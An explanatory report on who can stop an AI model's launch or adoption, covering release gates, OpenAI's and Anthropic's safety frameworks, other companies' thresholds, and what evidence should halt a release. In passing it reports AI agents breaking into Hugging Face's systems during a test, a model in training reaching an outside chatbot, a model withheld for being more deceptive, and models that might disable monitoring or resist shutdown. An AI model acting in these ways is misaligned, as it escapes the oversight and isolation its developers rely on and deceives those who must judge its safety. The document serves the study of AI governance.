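# Who can stop an AI launch or adoption, on what evidence, and what overrides the stop

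## What a launch decision is, and what it means to stop one

A launch makes an AI system available outside the team that built it, whether to the developer's other staff, to selected customers or to the public. An adoption is a decision by an organisation, such as a hospital, government agency, armed force or ordinary employer, to use an AI system in its own work. Usually somebody else built the system. The organisation that adopts and runs a system is called its deploying organisation, to distinguish it from the developer. Launches and adoptions both involve a go/no-go decision, the final choice of whether to proceed.

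A stop is any decision that prevents, delays, narrows or reverses a launch or an adoption. Postponing a release by a month counts, and so does releasing a system with a dangerous function switched off for most users. In September 2026, OpenAI put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI spoke only of a delay, but the decision was a stop under this definition.

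OpenAI did release the model before it, GPT-6 Astra, and published a fairly detailed account of the weeks before the release, so it is a usable example of the whole route.

### One model, from training to a hospital

Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. It began with training, which computes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. At this stage the developer decides alone. The developer can start a training run, pause it or throw the result away, and loses little except time and money by doing so.

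A stop can come as early as training, or even before training begins. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in the break-in, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure. It paused certain larger runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the main one of these on 28 August. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

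The first release gate comes at testing. A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone approves. OpenAI ties its gates to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards or a halt. The top level in cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

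Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit writing. OpenAI did not fully trust the result because the security flaws in the benchmark might have appeared in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

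Under OpenAI's rules, the company can still release a model after this finding, but it must first have safeguards, measures that reduce the harm a system can do, strong enough to lower the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch, chiefly automatic classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole, but *Path to Astra* does not say which person or committee made that judgement. Stopping the release at this point would have been easy, because hardly anyone outside the company had used the model.

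Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, often comes before any public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal ones. It cites researchers who suspect that formal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies of the model. A company can cut off its own staff's access in minutes, but it is harder to remove what the model has already contributed, such as code it wrote or research that went into its successor. To address this, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of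 advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Limited access came next, a stage at which the developer still decides but chooses who gets access as well as the conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that the first outsiders to get Astra's full hacking ability were a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government, who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would watch how the model did with this group before widening access. The ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At this stage a developer can revoke access account by account.

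Most people use "launch" to mean general release. After it, OpenAI can still withdraw Astra or replace it with an earlier version, which is called a rollback, but doing either then disrupts customers as well as OpenAI. Astra's general release was also a partial stop, since most users got the model without its most advanced hacking functions.

Suppose a hospital buys access to Astra to draft discharge summaries. The decision now belongs to people who had no say in the earlier ones: whoever holds the authority in that hospital, perhaps an executive board that takes advice from clinicians and the staff responsible for patient data. OpenAI's tests measured whether the model could break into computers and whether it kept within its instructions. The hospital needs its own trial to find out whether the model will leave a drug allergy out of a summary. It can start with one ward and switch the system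 off later, but it can't undo a treatment that a doctor chose because of a wrong summary. Switching off also gets harder over time, as staff lose the habit of the procedure that the system replaced. The hospital doesn't fully control its own adoption either, because it loses this version of Astra if OpenAI withdraws it, whatever the board prefers.

### Evidence, authority and whether a stop holds

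People who argue about a launch often treat three questions as one: what the evidence shows, who has the authority to act on it, and whether their action is overridden.

Evidence includes test results, incident reports and expert opinion. A developer may assemble it into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evidence alone doesn't stop a launch. Someone also needs a veto, the power to block a decision that others want to take. If a safety team has alarming results but no veto, it can only give advice, which its managers may decline without breaking any rule. An executive who can stop a release may also approve it without asking for a test whose results would have worried them.

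An override means proceeding despite a stop, or despite evidence that should have led to one under the organisation's own rules. An organisation can therefore override its rules even if nobody said "stop", by going ahead with a release after a result crosses a limit those rules set.

Lifting a stop is not an override if the conditions for lifting it have been met. OpenAI says it restarted its large training run on 28 August only after new safety and security requirements were in place. If so, the stop worked as intended. But OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has met a condition or quietly relaxed it. This is one reason some people want the power to stop to be held outside the company. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has proposed letting regulators block internal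 training and deployment as well as commercial release.

Whether a stop held is a separate question from whether it was wise. A stop based on a bad test can keep a useful system from patients who need it, so overriding a stop is not necessarily wrong.

### Why the moment of launch matters

How much a later stop can achieve depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send it requests and get answers without receiving the weights. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, tighten the filters, close an account or take the model down for everyone. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them (train them further), which can include removing the model's tendency to refuse requests.

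Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete the download page but not the copies on other people's disks. The go/no-go decision for an open-weight model therefore has to rest on what the developer knows on launch day, plus some allowance for what others will later get out of the model. With a hosted launch, the developer can learn from use and reverse the decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe the cycle that risk standards expect: assess the risk, add safeguards, assess again, and if the risk is still unacceptable, add more safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model from the market, which is impossible once the weights are published.

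A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but that does nothing about malware the model has already helped to write. It also doesn't stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model as if it were open-weight. This is why developers pay attention to the security of model files long before any release.

### Where the practice came from

The best-known early stop concerned GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. In May, MIT Technology Review recounts,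 it moved from withholding the model to what it called "staged release", a plan to publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before going on. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the point of starting small was to learn from a mistake that would do less harm. A version of about 350 million parameters came out in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November.

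OpenAI gathered evidence between stages, with help from outside researchers. A Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also written in August that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, and in November its own detector reached about 95%. OpenAI still released the model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was not an override, because OpenAI had never made detection a condition. It had listed factors to weigh without saying what result would block the next stage. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, since more than five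 groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models by November. Some companies' rules now address that situation with a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them.

The company frameworks of 2023 tried to set risk thresholds in advance, which GPT-2's release had lacked. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea that year, and the first company policy followed in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A UK government paper on emerging safety practices described the same approach, in which a company sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to specific safeguards at each, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing.

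At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risk below them, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The quotation is from AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes the same promise.

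The promise is strong on what should follow from the evidence but much weaker on who decides and what can override a stop. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the same press release that regulation would have to accompany it.

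Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR could find twelve published policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The framework from Cohere, one of the original sixteen signatories, set no conditions for halting either.

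## How AI companies set release gates

Most published policies describe roughly the same kind of gate, which requires safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability. They differ in which models the company must test, how much the verdict depends on judgement, and what happens when the safeguards fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out each step at length. OpenAI published this second version in April 2025 and still used it to assess its most capable models in autumn 2026.

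The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself). Each area has a threat model describing how the ability could lead to severe harm, and two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

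### From a trained model to a decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model that may be good enough at biology to help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI first has to determine whether its framework covers the launch. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also includes agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change a lot, such as when OpenAI is about to publish their weights. Unclear cases go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company.

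Next, OpenAI runs automated tests, which measure proxies because it can't have people build a weapon to find out whether the model helps. Experts wrote questions on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI also tests whether the model can work with other tools, for instance to order ingredients online. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.

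OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available software for using tools. The ordinary model's refusals could hide abilities that an attacker may find a way to use. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker would. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

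The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report, which also notes anything that affects their interpretation. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical. It may instead find that the model has crossed one of those thresholds, or ask for a "deep dive". This is a slower study, such as a laboratory trial, an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability, or an assessment by an independent evaluator. The SAG makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, so it can decide that a model that exceeded an indicative threshold hasn't crossed the actual High or Critical threshold.

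If the model is High, OpenAI lists the plausible ways this launch could lead to severe harm, picks safeguards for each, and decides how to measure them and how well they must perform. It considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm of their own accord. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses even when people try to trick it, that monitoring will catch the user before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people will get access. For misaligned models, it might argue that the model can't carry out a harmful task alone or lacks the permissions it would need. OpenAI puts its arguments and evidence in a Safeguards Report, which is in effect a safety case, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any limitations.

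The SAG then judges whether the residual risk is low enough. It weighs the model's abilities, the threat, how well the safeguards work and the baseline risk from other developers' models. Because the baseline can change, a model that fails one year could pass the next with the same safeguards if a rival has released something similar in between. The framework also has a marginal-risk clause. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

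OpenAI sets no number for acceptable residual risk. Individual safeguards have their own pass marks, but the overall test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about that. The SAG is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. Its listed options don't include recommending that OpenAI abandon a model.

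### High and Critical

A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical ability creates a threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

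In practice, the difference is mostly timing. When a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Until those safeguards are in place, it can keep training the model and let its staff use it, provided it protects the weights well enough. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can hack could disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to catch other problems. For High self-improvement, OpenAI's table of thresholds lists only security controls.

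OpenAI requires the safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A thief, a malicious employee or the model itself could cause harm while the model is still in the laboratory, so a gate just before launch would come too late. If OpenAI hasn't worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its rule is to halt further development until it has.

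OpenAI had not worked that out when it published version 2. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), published on 27 October, still cited the April 2025 text. The rule is also loosely worded. The table of thresholds requires a halt until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing a document, well before it meets the main text's requirement for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

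Version 2 also changed what the gate measures. Under an earlier rule, which OpenAI described around the release of GPT-4o, a model rated above "Medium" could not be released until safeguards lowered its rating to Medium. Now a model rated High keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI separately assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. This seems to be an improvement, because a single rating after safeguards doesn't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with good filters, and only the dangerous one becomes a serious problem if somebody steals the weights.

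### What falls outside the gate

The framework lists an incremental update as an example of a covered launch only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in ability. The same applies to distilled models, smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones. If OpenAI has already found that the larger model isn't High, the smaller one will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. It is sensible not to repeat a laboratory trial for every bug fix, but someone has to notice the increase before the full procedure starts, and an unexpected increase is easy to miss without testing for it. Several small updates might also add up to a large one. The general rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold ought to cover that case, if whoever applies it compares the latest version with the last one that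 OpenAI assessed in full.

A company can also approve a launch using evidence from an earlier one. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones and need little new testing of them. In October 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI rated Terra Critical in cybersecurity and kept the protections it had built for Astra. If the two models are similar, reuse saves time without reducing safety. But a safeguard may work less well on the new model, or people may use a cheaper model in ways the original report didn't consider.

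Models that stay inside the company are a larger gap. Most of the framework's procedure concerns deployment, and it covers in-house agents only if they push the frontier forward substantially. OpenAI applies the framework to other models in development, at a point it chooses, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. A gate that depends on such forecasts will tend to miss models whose abilities the company underestimates. The model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

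OpenAI's framework has no gate for some harms. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, so version 2 has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI instead bans political campaigning with its products and investigates misuse. Nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown) are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting a High or Critical threshold. A harm that kills dozens of people doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe, although OpenAI has other safety processes for smaller harms.

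Companies choose different risks for their release gates to cover. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also includes it. OpenAI (2026) published this document in May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. But in it, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

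### OpenAI's three stages

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023, and the company said it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as developments that had raised the stakes. No new version appears to have come out by late November, so version 2 still seems to be in force.

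OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current practice, in which a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on the models to behave well. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI must approve a safety case before anyone can run a research job in which a model acts as an agent, and a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

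OpenAI reviews a model before deploying it internally, a step it regards as a major change in risk because a model that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 lists the tests that come first. Some check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI also tests whether the model's reasoning is easy to monitor, and it installs the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

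Before external deployment, OpenAI runs further safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes a system card, a document that reports the test results. For its most capable models, it adds tests by outsiders and also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised while staff were using the model. Having an internal stage helps because staff ask a model to do things that no test designer thought of, at a time when OpenAI can still keep it from the public.

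The November account adds a review before a model leaves the research environment, where version 2 often had none. It is less definite about what a model must do to pass. 日本時事新聞's summary gives no pass marks for the tests, and OpenAI writes that its determinations "may" go to the SAG, which leaves open how often they do. A stricter sequence of reviews doesn't remove the need for a rule about Critical models, which only a new version of the framework can supply.

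### Anthropic moves from thresholds to reports

Anthropic's policy began as a stricter version of the same idea. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of ability and matched each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached it.

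A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, if the model's abilities were far enough from the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and only after a further assessment confirmed that it didn't need even stronger ones. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

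On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this structure with version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its general pledge to pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and the safety levels have moved to a note in an appendix. A Risk Report is Anthropic's written assessment of the dangers from its models. The policy sets out what a report must cover, when it is due, what Anthropic may redact, how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get.

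Unlike a threshold, a Risk Report can cover several models at once and describe a danger that nobody anticipated when the policy was written, and an external reviewer can publicly disagree with it. But an unfavorable report doesn't stop a launch unless somebody reads it and decides to act.

The roadmap consists of safety goals with target dates, and some goals are quite specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September. An outsider can at least check the date and see what was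 compared. The same page archives goals that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified", so the company may change a goal it can't reach.

In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework shortly before its stock-market listing. The current version therefore seems to contain at least one provision that a change in circumstances can trigger.

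### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which METR included in its December 2025 comparison, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. It has separate levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. In the weapons category, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

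Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could produce them. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to consistently carry out complex biological laboratory work. Meta then asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta commits to stopping development. But the word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to reach, because a model may not meet it if people could do the same thing with another tool.

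The same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI's High threshold covers help to "novices", so the same model might be Critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI. Amazon has a single set of critical thresholds, and when a model crosses one, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards".

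The table below compares these gates. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are based on METR's comparison and describe their policies as of December 2025.

| Gate | Trigger | Required safeguard | If the safeguard falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model significantly increases an existing risk, e.g. helps novices make known biological weapons | Protection of the weights during development, and misuse safeguards before external deployment | No deployment until OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently reduced |
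| OpenAI, Critical | Model creates a new kind of threat, e.g. enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new agent | Safeguards and security during development, whatever the release plans | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Model passes a capability threshold | The next AI Safety Level, plus a further assessment | Pause in development and deployment |
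| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report falls due | Written risk assessment, with provisions for external review | No general pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Measures to reduce the risk | Conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Meta, critical | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Measures to reduce the risk | Halt to development |
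| Amazon | Model crosses a Critical Capability Threshold | "Appropriate safeguards", which the development team applies | Conditions for halting deployment, none for halting development |

### Which gates an outsider can check

The twelve policies that METR compared agree more on safeguards than on when to halt work on a model. All twelve describe measures to reduce the risk from deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

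A written condition is of limited use to outsiders if they can't tell whether a company has met it. To tell, they need to know the test, the pass mark and the result, and for most of these gates they lack at least one. The thresholds in OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies, and in Anthropic's earlier policy, rely heavily on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft reasonably defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of measuring these risks is young and that different models need different treatment. But when Microsoft decides a model is below such a threshold, an outsider can call the decision unreasonable but will struggle to show that it broke the rule.

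Magic, a company that builds coding models, and xAI rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most of the other companies, according to METR. Their gates come closest to being checkable by outsiders, at least where the company names the benchmark and publishes the score. But a model may do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training, a problem that made OpenAI distrust Astra's perfect score. xAI also says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, which doesn't commit it to using them.

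A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks. Only OpenAI has the records that would show this, and it would have to decide what counts as a generation. The rule that frontier training should have no live internet access is clearer, since a connection either exists or it doesn't, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to tell them about breaches. They know about one on 20 September 2026, when a model in training got a question through to an outside chatbot, because OpenAI reported it.

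Without help, outsiders can mostly verify only whether a company published something, such as a system card with a new model or a Risk Report on time. None of the safety thresholds described here is precise enough for an outsider to say with confidence, from public information alone, that a model passed or failed. People with inside access could do better. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems.

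AI companies face some pressure to make their gates measurable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide thresholds, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If companies measured perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare their models on one scale and see when a developer had reached a gate, but they would need another way to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient.

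## What evidence should halt a launch

A release gate works only if the people in charge of it agree on what counts as failing. Sometimes failure is clear because a model has exceeded a limit the company wrote down in advance. More often, they have an unfinished test, a worrying incident or an experienced colleague who thinks something is wrong, and they must decide how much weight to give it.

### Kinds of evidence

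A crossed capability threshold is the easiest evidence to act on, because the developer has already decided what should follow. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept a threshold in advance, since it requires no action until a model reaches it. But crossing a badly chosen threshold means little. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) looked mainly at Anthropic's first framework and criticised the lack of rigorous justification for specific numbers. Some thresholds, like OpenAI's indicative ones, exist only to prompt a closer look. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold"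 for cyberattacks.

A failed test shows that there is a problem, at least under the conditions of the test. Developers usually fix the model and test it again, which is reasonable, but each repeat on the same questions makes a pass less convincing, because the developer may have fixed only what the test measures. An unfinished test doesn't show whether there is a problem. If the company's rules required the test, it should still hold up the launch even when time has run out, because the company presumably wanted the answer.

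Sometimes a developer can neither establish that a model is dangerous nor rule it out. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, OpenAI determined that the model *may* have critical cyber abilities, so it applied its strictest security requirements. Later that month, it reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. Acting before the danger was established had relatively few drawbacks then because the public didn't yet have the model. Nobody can rule out every danger, however, so precautions should rest on specific evidence, such as the preliminary test results OpenAI had.

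A regression from the previous model is useful evidence when nobody has agreed on an absolute standard. People have already used the older model, so it provides a baseline, and a new model that is clearly worse needs an explanation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. An improvement is weaker evidence in favor of launching, because a model can be better than its predecessor and still be unsafe.

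An incident proves that something can happen, which a simulated test may not, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens. It also casts doubt on earlier tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests before it restored limited access. Developers also have to decide what counts as an incident. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that an attempt at serious misbehaviour should count even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. That seems right for a launch decision, because the safeguard may not work next time.

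An outside evaluator's finding carries extra weight because the evaluator doesn't need the launch to go ahead, though how much depends on what the evaluator could see and publish. Apollo Research, one of four firms OpenAI let in during November 2026, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an outsider's result contradicts the developer's own, the launch should at least wait until somebody knows why.

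Experienced testers sometimes notice a pattern that nobody has built a test for, so they have no number to offer. They also sometimes worry about things that turn out to be fine. Their unease can't show how big a problem is, but it can be a good reason to investigate.

### Who has to prove what

Much of this evidence is inconclusive, so the decision often depends on what happens when neither side can prove its point. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, about launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold for Florida. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers criticized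 the data as inconclusive. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission published its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* later that year. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the engineers at the meeting had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch. He called this the reverse of a normal flight review, in which the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

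The evidence against launching was stronger than it looked that night. People on the call had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The engineers were right, but they had one evening to make their case and lost it because of a bad graph.

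One disaster doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because commissions don't study launches that went well despite an engineer's objection. The argument for putting that burden on the launcher has four premises.

The evidence before a launch is almost always incomplete, and letting the launch go ahead is as much a choice as holding it back. Some rule therefore has to settle the cases in which neither side can prove its point.

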